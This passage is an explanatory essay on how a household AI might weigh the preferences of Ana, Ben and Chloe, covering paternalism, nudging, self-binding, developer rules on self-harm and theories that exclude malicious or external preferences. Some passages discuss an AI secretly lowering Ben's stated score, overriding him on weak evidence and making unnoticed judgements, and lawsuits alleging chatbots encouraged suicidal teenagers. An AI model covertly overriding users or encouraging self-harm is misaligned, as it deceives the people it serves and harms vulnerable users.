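Even if poker is bad for Ben, it does not follow that anyone may stop him. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may interfere with an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin separates the principle's claim that preventing harm to others can justify interference from its claim that a person's own good never can.

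Ben's losses could fall under either claim. If the AI refuses him poker because Ana would have to cover his rent, it is protecting Ana, but if it refuses only for his own good and against his wishes, it is being paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, because one believes it will benefit them. An AI that secretly changes Ben's score from 10 to 2 seems to meet all three conditions, but one that chooses the party because two other people want it more does not.

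Mill allowed one exception. If a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a bystander may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the danger. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg built on this in *Harm to Self* (1986). What he calls soft paternalism permits interfering with choices that are not sufficiently voluntary. Hard paternalism, which he rejects, also permits interfering with the voluntary choices of competent adults.

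Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, lists what makes a choice less voluntary on this view: duress, a factual mistake, an emotional state that makes clear thought difficult, bad reasoning, or little thought. Feinberg requires only that a choice be "voluntary enough", and the standard rises with the size of the possible harm and how hard it would be to reverse. Ben could therefore bet $20 on a whim, but staking his savings would require a sober and informed decision.

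This separates the four Bens fairly well. A soft paternalist may stop the mistaken Ben long enough to show him his bank statements, but must let the settled gambler and the generous brother play. The compulsive Ben's case is less clear, because he knows the facts and nobody is forcing him. Feinberg says that a fully voluntary choice reflects a person's stable values, which suggests that this Ben's choice is not fully voluntary. But Arneson points out that people sometimes voluntarily act against their settled values, and that someone's settled character may include a liking for impulsive decisions.

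Arneson mainly objects to the absolute ban on hard paternalism. He notes that a seat belt law barely restricts people's control over their lives, while a theocracy that dictates every important choice nearly abolishes it, yet both are paternalistic. He thinks it is "fanaticism" to refuse a tiny restriction on principle when it would prevent an enormous harm. This argument against absolutism is persuasive, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever interferes. A government that makes such judgements at least has to pass a law, while an AI could make thousands of them a day without anyone noticing.

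Feinberg also gives the present self authority over the future one. Suppose young people take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers usually regret it. Arneson explains that on Feinberg's view, the expected regret gives no soft-paternalist reason to ban smoking. Heathwood's theory of welfare gives the smokers' future desires as much weight as equally strong present ones. The two positions are compatible, but an AI that only maximised total desire satisfaction over a person's life would override the young smokers' choice whenever it expected enough regret.

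Most opponents of paternalism rely on some version of the distinction between hard and soft paternalism, as *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) observes after examining Feinberg's version and several others. An AI may find it more useful to distinguish, as Ben-Moshe does in *Internal and External Paternalism*, between a person who is wrong by a standard within his own outlook and one who is wrong by a standard entirely outside it. Ben's wish to stop gambling is an internal standard. If he had no such wish, the AI would have to supply the objection to his gambling itself.

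### Nudging people towards their own goals

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose arranging options so that people end up better off, "as judged by themselves", without losing any choices. An employer can enrol workers in a pension plan and let them leave easily, or a cafeteria can put fruit at eye level. Thaler and Sunstein call this libertarian paternalism, and they point out that somebody has to arrange the options anyway. The household AI could list poker last, or ask Ben to set a spending limit before it mentions the game.

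It is hard to say which judgement counts. Thaler and Sunstein mean the choices people would make with full information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016) that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, so that an economist can find the person's true preferences by removing the shell's errors. Psychology gives no reason to believe that such an agent exists.

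Suppose a customer takes cake or fruit, whichever the cafeteria displays first. Even with unlimited attention, intelligence and willpower, he may find cake more tempting when it is in front of him, and that is not an error of logic. If his preference really does vary with the display, he has no underlying preference between the two for the cafeteria to satisfy.

This is a strong objection to any AI that claims to infer from Ben's choices alone what the "real" Ben wants. It is a much weaker objection to plain factual corrections, such as warning the man at the river, and it is also weaker when someone complains about his own behaviour. Ben does complain about his, unlike the cafeteria customer, so an AI that helps him is responding to his complaint. Sugden would rather give people more opportunities than steer them towards better choices, but Ben's problem is that he has the opportunity to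 play.

### When an earlier self binds a later one

Ben could save the AI some guesswork by telling it on Monday to refuse any request for poker on Friday. Such arrangements are often called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. They are permissible on Feinberg's view because a person's authority over his own life includes the authority to commit himself.

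Some existing schemes work this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Save More Tomorrow, in which employees agree now to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. In Britain, people can use GAMSTOP to exclude themselves from licensed gambling websites for a minimum period they choose, and they cannot cancel until that period ends.

The arrangement suited Ulysses because he knew what the danger was and when it would pass. Ben may find his Fridays harder to predict. He might say that his brother is in town for one night and they want to play for matchsticks. If the AI allows exceptions for good reasons, Ben will probably have a good reason every Friday, but if it allows none, it will refuse a harmless game that Ben would have happily permitted on Monday.

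The earlier decision may also be the worse one. Ben might have made it an hour after a heavy loss, or because Ana threatened to move out. The AI should therefore check that the commitment was voluntary enough, and check more carefully the longer the commitment lasts. Otherwise it would enforce one emotional decision against another simply because Ben made that one first.

Sometimes a person's earlier and later selves want conflicting things and neither has made a mistake. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He expects to lose his ideals as he grows older, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. Decades later he asks her to revoke it because he has come to value different things, not because he is weak-willed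 or confused. An AI that always obeys the earlier instruction gives the young man permanent power over his older self, while an AI that always obeys the latest instruction makes the document useless.

A reasonable compromise would be to let Ben choose what the commitment covers (say, games for money), how long it lasts, and how he can get out of it. He could tighten the rule immediately, but a request to loosen it would take effect only after 48 hours. This works if his craving passes within two days. If he still wants to play after that, he isn't necessarily right, but the AI has less reason to treat his request as a passing urge. He might also gamble elsewhere. GAMSTOP does not cover unlicensed sites, and if he can't play at home, he may end up in a casino with higher stakes.

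### Developers' rules on risk and self-harm

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that when someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. It also warns against serving people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and it accepts people's reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. On this basis, Claude could help the settled gambler plan his evening but should be wary of helping the compulsive one keep gambling.

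OpenAI's Model Spec, its rulebook for model behaviour, takes a similar position on choices that put only the user at risk. The model may express concern and offer resources, but it should respect the user's decision. Both companies make an exception for suicide and self-harm. The Model Spec forbids the assistant to encourage or enable self-harm. Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if the business deploying Claude instructs otherwise. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal problems, but only if there are no signs of risk.

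Feinberg's sliding standard supports this difference. Death is irreversible, and a suicidal crisis often passes, so a request made during one needs far more scrutiny than a request for help with a risky sport. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the argument that people who know they could become depressed might all agree in advance to short-term intervention. Both arguments favour keeping the person safe and getting human help, but they would not justify general control over unhappy people's lives.

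OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is roughly 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and count because they are rare. The estimate does not measure whether ChatGPT made anyone better or worse.

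OpenAI also reported that in difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. The company designed and graded this test itself. When it asked clinicians to judge responses to mental health conversations, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

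Several families have sued chatbot companies over deaths. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in a federal court in Florida, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead, which meant they were legally adequate if true. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with her and several other families, before any court had found the companies liable.

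In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November, arguing that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. Also that month, seven more lawsuits in California accused OpenAI of contributing to deaths or psychological harm. No court had tried any of these claims by January 2026.

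The boys in these two cases were minors, and Mill limited his principle to adults. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles to the Model Spec that put the safety of users under 18 ahead of other goals. A chatbot has to estimate a user's age to apply such rules, and it can get the age wrong as easily as it can misjudge why Ben wants to play.

### If the AI is wrong about Ben

Suppose the AI concludes that Ben, on reflection, would give poker a 2. Poker's total falls from 17 to 9, and the party wins with 16. The party wins whenever Ben's score for poker is below 9, so the exact figure hardly matters. The more important question is whether the AI should correct his score at all.

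| What Ben would say on reflection | AI chooses poker | AI chooses the party |
|---|---|---|
| Poker deserves a 10 | Total 17, Ben gets 10 | Total 16, Ben gets 5 |
| Poker deserves a 2 | Total 9, Ben gets 2 | Total 16, Ben gets 5 |

If the AI wrongly overrides Ben, the household loses one point and Ben loses five. If it wrongly defers to him, the household loses seven points and Ben loses three. An AI that maximises the expected total will therefore override him on weak evidence. If *q* is the probability that the correction is right, poker's expected total is 17 − 8*q*, which is less than the party's 16 whenever *q* is above 1/8. The AI would choose the party even if it were 85 percent sure that Ben meant his 10.

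The result is different if the AI considers only Ben's interests. Poker is then worth 10 − 8*q* to him and the party is worth 5, so the party is better only if *q* is above 5/8. When *q* is between 1/8 and 5/8, the AI chooses the party although poker has the higher expected value for Ben. The AI may have good reasons for this choice, but it can't honestly tell Ben that the choice is for his own good.

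The AI may also get the number right but the reason wrong. If Ben is hosting the game for his brother, his own enjoyment of poker might really be a 2. By lowering his score, the AI would make the waiter's mistake and disregard a sacrifice he had chosen to make. The brother does not live in the household, so nobody else's score represents his interests. If Ben were hosting for Chloe, her own score would already include her enjoyment. Counting Ben's concern for her in full would then count Chloe twice, which is the reverse of Desdemona's problem.

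The AI can avoid many of these errors by telling Ben what it plans to do and why. Stanford's *Whose Preferences?*, a set of course slides on learning from human preferences, recommends respecting people's preferences by default. It allows an AI to override a preference when it severely harms others, when the person formed it under poor conditions such as fatigue or manipulation, or when individual choices add up to collective harm. Even then, the AI should explain the override, record the harm it is meant to prevent and let the person appeal.

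Ben might appeal on the grounds that he has already quit gambling for money, or that the game is for his brother. He might also appeal to persuade the AI to let him gamble again, so the AI should give more weight to facts it can check than to how strongly he protests. If it still concludes that 2 is the right score, the party wins with 16 points, 6 of which come from Chloe's wish to spoil Ana's evening.

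## Preferences for harm to other people

Chloe's wish to spoil Ana's evening is a malicious preference: a preference, held for its own sake, that another person be worse off. The reasons for correcting Ben's score do not apply to hers. She may know exactly how Ana will feel, have thought about it calmly and see nothing wrong with wanting it, and getting it would do her no harm. An AI that maximises preference satisfaction still has to decide whether to help her.

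*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) quotes a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a society's majority despises a minority so much that merely knowing the minority is there upsets them. If the minority is small enough and the prejudice strong enough, a utilitarian who adds everything up may have to favour removing the minority. Williams asked whether the majority's discomfort should count at all.

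The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point by comparing two futures with the same utility scores. Suppose, for illustration, that a rich man has a utility of 10 and a poor man has 4. In one future, the government taxes the rich man and gives the money to the poor man, which leaves the rich man at 8 and the poor man at 7. In the other, it leaves the money alone and lets the poor man torture the rich man, with the same resulting scores. The total rises from 14 to 15 either way, so anyone who thinks the torture is worse must be using information that the scores leave out.

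Sen concluded that a moral theory cannot rely on utilities alone. Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, agreed that utilities leave something out, but argued that the reason someone wants a thing is still information about their preferences. If he is right, an AI could treat the two futures differently and still base its decisions on what people want, as long as it knows why they want it.

### Smart's and Hare's case for counting malice

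Some utilitarians would count the torturer's pleasure. J. J. C. Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself. He imagined a universe whose only inhabitant wrongly believes that there are other people in agony, and is delighted about it. Smart thought this universe was better than one in which the same man had the same belief and was miserable. On his account, sadists disgust us because in the real world they always do harm, and a utilitarian already counts that harm as the victims' pain.

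R. M. Hare makes a similar argument in the essay collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). He expects that giving sadistic desires their full weight will almost never lead to letting a sadist act on them. The victim's suffering normally exceeds the sadist's pleasure, and the sadist can often find a substitute pleasure or even be cured. Letting him act would also have enormous side effects, presumably including fear among other potential victims.

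Hare accepts that his theory implies that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, it ought to be satisfied. He thinks it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong, and he denies that our horror at the imaginary case is evidence against his theory. He argues that people get their moral intuitions from general principles they learn as children, and that good teachers choose these principles to work in situations people will actually meet. An archangel with unlimited time and knowledge could work out the right answer in a far-fetched case, but Hare sees no reason to expect an ordinary person's intuitions to match it.

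Chang replies that this shows only that our intuitions might be wrong about such cases. Someone could have all the facts and plenty of time to consider the Nazi's desire, and still conclude that it is no reason to do anything.

Hare's defence also works less well for an AI than for a person. An AI that adds up everyone's scores makes the archangel's calculation without the archangel's knowledge. Hare thought ordinary children would get such calculations wrong, so he wanted educators to teach them firm general principles instead. Developers could take his advice and train an AI never to treat someone's pleasure in harm as a reason for causing it. They would then exclude malicious preferences in practice, even if they agreed with Hare that these count in theory.

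### Why enough sadists outweigh any victim

Hare's Nazi is unrealistic because his desire is so intense. Chang points out that many people with weaker desires can also outweigh the victims' losses. Suppose that *n* people each gain *s* from a cruel act, and *m* victims each lose *v*. The act raises the total whenever *ns* is greater than *mv*, which means whenever *n*/*m* is greater than *v*/*s*. Some ratio of sadists to victims is large enough, however mild the pleasure and however terrible the suffering. If one victim loses 1,000 points and each sadist gains one, 1,001 sadists are enough to raise the total.

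Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, used the same argument against Hare in 1988. Hare answered that the ratio needed to justify such persecution would border on fantasy. Chang doubts this, because ethnic hatreds can be very violent and the victims may be few. The internet further weakens Hare's answer, because ten million people can watch a video of one person's humiliation. If each gains a thousandth of a point from that person's distress, their pleasure totals 10,000 points.

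Hare also suggested that it is better to encourage people to give up harmful pleasures than to satisfy those pleasures. This is often true, but as Chang says, the argument makes the case against genocide depend on whether the majority's hatred can change. Most people would still oppose genocide if they learned that the hatred could not change.

The AI could count malice at a fraction of its strength, but enough sadists would still outweigh the victim unless that fraction were zero. If the AI multiplies each sadist's gain by *d*, the act raises the total when *n*/*m* is greater than *v*/(*ds*). Counting malice at 1 percent therefore raises the number of sadists needed from 1,001 to 100,001. A fixed limit on the total weight of malice would stop it from growing with the number of sadists, but the AI would still allow any harm smaller than the limit.

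The household shows how this can happen. At a tenth of its strength, Chloe's spite raises the party from 10 points to 10.6, so the quiet evening wins with 14. Suppose six of her friends move in. They don't care how they spend the evening, but they dislike Ana as much as Chloe does. At 0.6 each, the seven of them raise the party to 14.2, and it wins. If the AI ignores spite, the party stays at 10 however many friends move in.

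Excluding malicious preferences may not protect a victim when many people enjoy something harmful for innocent reasons. Many viewers of a humiliating video may simply find it funny and would enjoy it just as much if an actor had staged it. Because they don't wish anyone ill, their pleasure still counts towards the total and can outweigh the victim's distress. Protecting the victim then requires a limit on how far many small gains can outweigh one person's large loss.

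### Harsanyi's and Goodin's reasons for exclusion

Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the total, even when they are a person's true preferences. He argues that utilitarians have obligations to other people because of a general goodwill towards them. Goodwill towards Chloe gives the AI a reason to help her enjoy herself, but it cannot oblige the AI to help her hurt Ana, because the AI is supposed to have just as much goodwill towards Ana. Harsanyi adds that a malicious person remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality", so Chloe's liking for music and company still counts as much as anyone else's.

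Someone who accepts utilitarianism for a different reason may not accept this. Harsanyi also argued for utilitarianism by asking what a self-interested person would choose given an equal chance of being anybody. That person might turn out to be a sadist, and so would want sadistic pleasures to count. Chang answers this objection by arguing that equal concern for everyone is a better starting point than self-interest behind a veil of ignorance. That seems right for an AI that serves several people, but it means the case for exclusion rests on a moral view about why preferences matter.

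Goodin calls removing such preferences "laundering". In *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 1995), he observes that philosophers embarrassed by perverse preferences tend to turn to rights that protect people from one another. He thinks they give up on preferences too soon and should first try laundering them. He looks for grounds for laundering in the decision procedure itself, since the reasons for adding up people's preferences may also be reasons to leave some out.

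The household illustrates such a ground fairly clearly. Ana prefers the quiet evening to the party by 6 points, and Chloe's spite adds exactly 6 points to the party. If the AI counts the spite, the party beats the quiet evening by 16 to 14. If it leaves out both the spite and everything Ana wants, the party wins by the same margin, 9 to 7. Counting Chloe's spite therefore has the same effect on this comparison as ignoring Ana. An AI that was adding up preferences to give everyone a say would have a good reason not to count the spite.

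Sen and Williams raise two problems with Harsanyi's version. One is how to define an antisocial preference. A rule against any preference that opposes other people's preferences would cover many moral attitudes, including Harsanyi's own objection to envy. They conclude that he is making a moral judgement that no formal test can capture. Harsanyi partly concedes this. He notes that the philosopher Leonard Nelson distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without giving a clear criterion, and says that a satisfactory theory of the difference would be a major step forward.

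Separating Chloe's spite from her other preferences also poses a mathematical problem. An AI can measure her utility by offering her gambles, but those gambles concern whole evenings, spite included. It needs to know what she would choose without the spite. The AI could ask her to rate a party that Ana was looking forward to. If Chloe's score fell from 10 to 4, the 6-point drop would be a reasonable estimate of her spite. But this assumes that her motives simply add up. If she enjoys the music more because it is keeping Ana awake, there may be no fact about how many points come from the music and how many from the spite.

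### Malice, envy and pride in Russell's formula

In his slides, Russell suggests that an AI should "zero out" sadism, pride and envy, which he groups together as negative altruism. *Human Compatible* gives a formula that helps to explain the grouping. Let *c* be Chloe's own wellbeing, meaning how well her life is going apart from her feelings about Ana, and let *a* be Ana's. Chloe's utility is then

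*U* = *c* + *ka*

The coefficient *k* shows how much she cares about Ana. It is positive if she is fond of Ana, zero if she is indifferent, and negative if she gains from Ana's misfortune. Russell then adds a term for envy, which lowers Chloe's utility when Ana is better off than she is, and a term for pride, which raises it when she is better off than Ana:

*U* = *c* + *ka* − *e*(*a* − *c*) + *p*(*c* − *a*)

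Collecting the terms gives

*U* = (1 + *e* + *p*)*c* + (*k* − *e* − *p*)*a*

Envy and pride therefore increase the weight that Chloe gives to her own wellbeing and, like malice, reduce the weight she gives to Ana's. Her choices depend only on the ratio of the two weights, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change the choices it predicts. The table shows three versions of Chloe with the same ratio.

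| Chloe's motives | *k* | *e* + *p* | Weight on her own wellbeing | Weight on Ana's | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | −0.2 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Indifference with some envy | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| Affection with a lot of envy and pride | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.875 | −0.375 | −0.2 |

All three would give up one point of their own wellbeing if it made Ana lose more than five, so the AI cannot tell from their choices which Chloe it is dealing with. If it removed only the envy and pride, the first Chloe would still want to hurt Ana, the second would not care about her, and the third would make sacrifices for her. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that what people want cannot be inferred from their behaviour alone.

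A more realistic formula might apply envy only when Ana is ahead and pride only when Chloe is. The AI could then observe one ratio in each situation, but it would still have to work out three numbers from two ratios. It could ask Chloe about her motives, although people rarely admit to envy.

The AI can avoid the problem by treating any negative combined weight on Ana's wellbeing as zero. It then never counts Ana's loss as Chloe's gain, whatever her motive. But it then also ignores the third Chloe's affection. The AI would also have to reset the weight on Chloe's own wellbeing to 1, or her envy would still make her count for more than other people.

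### When nobody is worse off

Excluding malice completely can also give strange results. Vallentyne (1991), in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, calls welfare "unauthorized" when it comes from suspect attitudes such as malice, envy or a wish to meddle. He argues that a moral theory should give such welfare a limited role rather than ignore it or take it at face value.

In his example, Robert chooses the music for himself and Maria. He likes disco and opera equally, while Maria likes only disco. In one case, Robert also enjoys making Maria listen to music she dislikes. In the other, Maria has a suspect wish as well, because she badly wants Robert to listen to opera.

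| Case | Music | Robert, suspect welfare left out | Maria, suspect welfare left out | Robert, everything counted | Maria, everything counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Robert has a suspect wish | Disco | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| | Opera | 60 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Both have suspect wishes | Disco | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| | Opera | 60 | 0 | 120 | 70 |

When only Robert has a suspect wish, a utilitarian who counts everything is indifferent between disco and opera, since each totals 120. That seems wrong, because opera ties with disco only if we count Robert's pleasure at Maria's expense. Without that pleasure, opera totals 60 and disco wins. When both have suspect wishes, excluding those wishes still makes disco win by 120 to 60. But now both would rather have opera, and it is hard to see who benefits from not playing it.

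Vallentyne first finds the option or options that would be best if suspect welfare were left out. Then, counting all welfare, he rules out any alternative that gives somebody less than every one of those options would, a condition he calls No Worsening. From the options that remain, he chooses the one with the highest total, again counting all welfare. This method rules out opera in the case where it leaves Maria with 0 instead of 60, but selects it in the case where both of them gain. If jazz would give Robert 50 and Maria 150, its total of 200 would exceed opera's 190, but Vallentyne would rule it out because disco would have given Robert 60.

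No Worsening is too strict when very many people would each gain a lot and one person would lose very little. Vallentyne admits that it may seem implausible in such cases, and he calls his conditions first approximations. They work well for Smart's deluded sadist, whose pleasure harms nobody, and for someone who enjoys cruelty to video game characters.

Rewarding an AI for satisfying harmless spite would give it a reason to make people more spiteful, and some of the new spite might become harmful. Developers could let the AI satisfy such wishes without rewarding it for doing so, as with Ana's new enthusiasm for the party.

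### Wanting a wrongdoer to suffer

Chloe might bear Ana ill will because Ana borrowed her bicycle, wrecked it and never apologised. Chloe could then want the party because she hopes Ana will learn to treat her better, or because she wants Ana to suffer for what she did. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* counts vengefulness as a form of spite when someone values the harm for its own sake, but not when they punish for a further purpose such as deterrence.

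One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether Chloe would still want the punishment if it could not change anyone's behaviour, though she may not know. The group cites a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, which found evidence that people do not consciously think about deterrence when they decide how to take revenge, and sometimes take it in ways that would not deter anyone. Even if the desire for revenge evolved because it deters others, a person who feels it may still want the harm itself.

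An AI can often serve the purpose behind a harmful preference without causing the harm. It could help Chloe ask for an apology and the price of a new bicycle, neither of which requires Ana to fail an exam. Some people would object that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if nobody benefits. If they hold this as a principle of justice and feel no ill will, Harsanyi's argument against malice does not clearly apply to them. But the household AI has heard only Chloe's side, and it seems better to leave punishment to people or institutions that hear both sides.

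An AI might also learn vengefulness from people. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that an AI trained to imitate people who retaliate even when they gain nothing could come to value retaliation for its own sake. It suggests filtering such examples out of the training data and giving human demonstrators clearer instructions. Removing every example of punishment would go too far, because an AI that never responds to bad treatment may be easy to exploit. The group says researchers still need good tests for telling spite from justified punishment, so these suggestions are starting points for research.

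### Competing for status

Anyone who wants to win a race wants the other runners to lose. Sen and Williams presume that Harsanyi does not mean to exclude a preference just because satisfying it prevents others from satisfying theirs, as happens in any competition. A useful test is whether the winner would also welcome harm to her rivals that does not affect the result. A runner who is pleased that her rival fell ill a month after the race wants more than to win.

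Status is harder to classify because wanting it means wanting to be better off than other people. The alignment researcher TurnTrout's notes on *Human Compatible* connect Russell's treatment of envy with positional goods, which are goods, such as first place, that not everyone can have. If everyone wants to be the richest person in town, an AI cannot please them all by making the town richer.

Russell's formula shows when counting envy and pride changes the AI's choice. Suppose that Chloe and Ana are equally envious and proud and care equally about each other. When the AI adds up their utilities, the envy and pride terms cancel, leaving (1 + *k*)(*a* + *c*), so it makes the same choice whether or not it counts them. But if only Chloe is envious, with *e* + *p* = 0.25, and neither of them otherwise cares about the other, the total is 1.25*c* + 0.75*a*. The AI would then give Chloe a benefit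 worth 3 points to her rather than give Ana one worth 4, because 3.75 is more than 3. Counting envy therefore favours the more envious person, which is a good reason to leave it out.

A person may have little control over how much status matters to her. Vallentyne suggests that a theory could treat an excessive concern for being richer than others more leniently if it came from biology or early childhood than if the person chose to develop it. That may be a fair way to judge her, but it does not help the people who would get less as a result.

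### Distress that comes from prejudice

Some people in Williams's majority may suffer real anxiety when a minority family moves in next door. They may not have chosen their prejudice, and the anxiety is as unpleasant as any other. Williams suggested that a utilitarian could disregard pain that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. But disregarding it entirely seems callous, since a doctor would still treat the insomnia of a man who lies awake hating his neighbours.

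It seems more reasonable to count the distress as a reason to help the man, but not as a reason to move the neighbours. Vallentyne's procedure gives this result. If prejudice is left out, the best option is for the family to stay, so No Worsening rules out evicting them. If the AI can also raise the man's full welfare by offering him someone to talk to, without lowering anyone else's, the procedure favours making the offer.

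Prejudice can also cause suffering in people who do not share it. Chang cites *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984). A Florida court had taken a child away from her white mother after the mother married a Black man, reasoning that other people's prejudice would make the child's life harder. The US Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that private biases may be beyond the law's reach but that "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect".

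Harsanyi's exclusion would not have produced that ruling. The child was not malicious, so any distress from teasing would count in full, and an AI that maximised the total might have moved her to spare her from it. The prejudiced neighbours would then have got their way even though the AI had not counted their preferences. To avoid this, an AI has to consider who is causing a harm as well as who suffers it, and look first for ways to stop the people causing it.

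### The household without Chloe's spite

Removing the 6 points of spite leaves Chloe with 4 for the party, which is what the music and company are worth to her. With Ben's score for poker still at 2, the table becomes:

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet evening | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| Poker for money | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Party | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |

The quiet evening wins with 14 points. Vallentyne's procedure also selects the quiet evening, because the party would leave Ana with 1 instead of 7. The AI does not need to measure Chloe's spite exactly, since the quiet evening beats the party as long as spite accounts for more than 2 of her 10 points. Part of her low score for the quiet evening may also be spite, if she dislikes the plan because Ana would enjoy it. Removing that too would increase the quiet evening's lead.

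The result depends more on the AI being right about Ben. If he really meant his 10 for poker, poker would win with 17 whatever the AI did about Chloe.

The AI could also mistake Chloe's motive for spite. Before it lowers her score, it should ask how she would feel about the party if Ana had no exam and was looking forward to it. If Chloe still gives it a 10, she wasn't hoping to upset Ana, and the party should keep its 16 points. Chloe might explain that she thinks Ana studies too much and should spend more evenings with other people. Then she wishes Ana no harm, but part of her score still comes from her opinion of how Ana should live.

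## Preferences about how other people live

If 6 of Chloe's 10 points for the party come from her opinion that Ana should go out more, a rule against malice still counts them, and the party beats the quiet evening by 16 to 14. Ana loses her evening of revision, just as she would if Chloe were trying to spite her.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a rule that leaves out the 6 points. He distinguishes personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. Chang quotes his example of a law school that excludes Black applicants. A white applicant might favour the exclusion because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises Black people, which is an external one. He might have both.

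An external preference doesn't have to be hostile. Someone who is pleased when Black students do well, but more pleased when white students do, has an external preference. So does someone who thinks contraception is immoral and nobody should use it. Chloe's opinion about Ana's social life is also external, and the quiet evening wins when that opinion is left out, as it did when her spite was left out.

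### Double counting or undercounting

Suppose Ana and Chloe both want the last place on a pottery course, and each gives it 5 points. Ben doesn't want the place himself, but he thinks more highly of Chloe than of Ana and gives 2 points to Chloe getting it. If the AI counts all these preferences, Chloe wins by 7 points to 5. Dworkin calls this double counting, because Chloe benefits from her own preference and again from Ben's regard for her. Ana loses only because Ben thinks less of her, and Dworkin argues that this is incompatible with treating her as an equal.

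H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that ignoring external preferences is undercounting. Ben cares who gets the place, so an AI that ignores this counts only some of what he wants.

Who is right depends on what each person's equal say should cover. Ben had his full say when the AI recorded that he doesn't want to make pots if that say covers only his own life, but not if it covers everything he cares about. Chang concludes that the charge of double counting assumes what it needs to prove. Dworkin later wrote that the phrase was "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it".

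Dworkin's fuller argument is that utilitarians believe everyone's preferences should have equal weight, while a Nazi wants Jews' preferences to have less. A utilitarian who thinks the Nazi is wrong about this cannot treat his wish as just another taste. Chang sees no strict contradiction, since one can reject a theory and still count the wishes of people who believe it. But he thinks the position is awkward, because the utilitarian then acts partly on views he considers baseless, at the expense of people who don't share them. Counting such wishes would be a practical danger in a powerful AI, since anyone who persuaded enough people to disapprove of a minority could change how the AI treated that minority.

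How strongly people feel about others' lives also seems to be the wrong thing to measure. In an essay reprinted in *Rights* (Nino, 1992), Scanlon imagines a majority feverishly committed to making everyone follow its religious practices and a minority lukewarm about religion. He argues that this difference in intensity has no bearing on how much religious freedom the minority should have.

### Losing affection and public spirit

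Dworkin's rule also excludes kind wishes, such as a father's wish for his daughter to do well or a stranger's wish for earthquake victims to have tents, because these are preferences about what someone else gets. It even excludes political ideals that many people admire, such as the wish for society to put its poorest members first.

There is a good case for excluding preferences based on affection when people compete for the same thing. Suppose two children need the last place at a nursery, and one has six doting relatives while the other has none. An AI that counted the relatives' wishes could give the first child the place even if the second needed it more. Harsanyi at first counted people's concern for their family and friends, but by 1988 he agreed with Dworkin that it should be excluded.

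Excluding the stranger's concern for the earthquake victims does little damage if the AI already counts the victims' own preferences. But if it counts only its users' preferences, the stranger may be the only person included who cares what happens to the victims. Designers who adopt Dworkin's rule therefore have to be more careful about whose personal preferences they include.

Dworkin goes further and excludes some personal preferences that depend on external ones, such as that of an ascetic who wants less for himself so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner who followed this rule would see no benefit in the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and would have a reason to make them recycle less. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell give the example of an opera singer who would not perform for the money alone but does so because she enjoys pleasing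 an audience. They say that she should not perform according to Dworkin's theory.

Chang's remedy is to count people's moral views when they affect how those people want to live, but not when they concern how others should live. Someone who objects to pornography can therefore ask not to see it in the street, but her objection gives the AI no reason to stop her neighbour from watching it at home.

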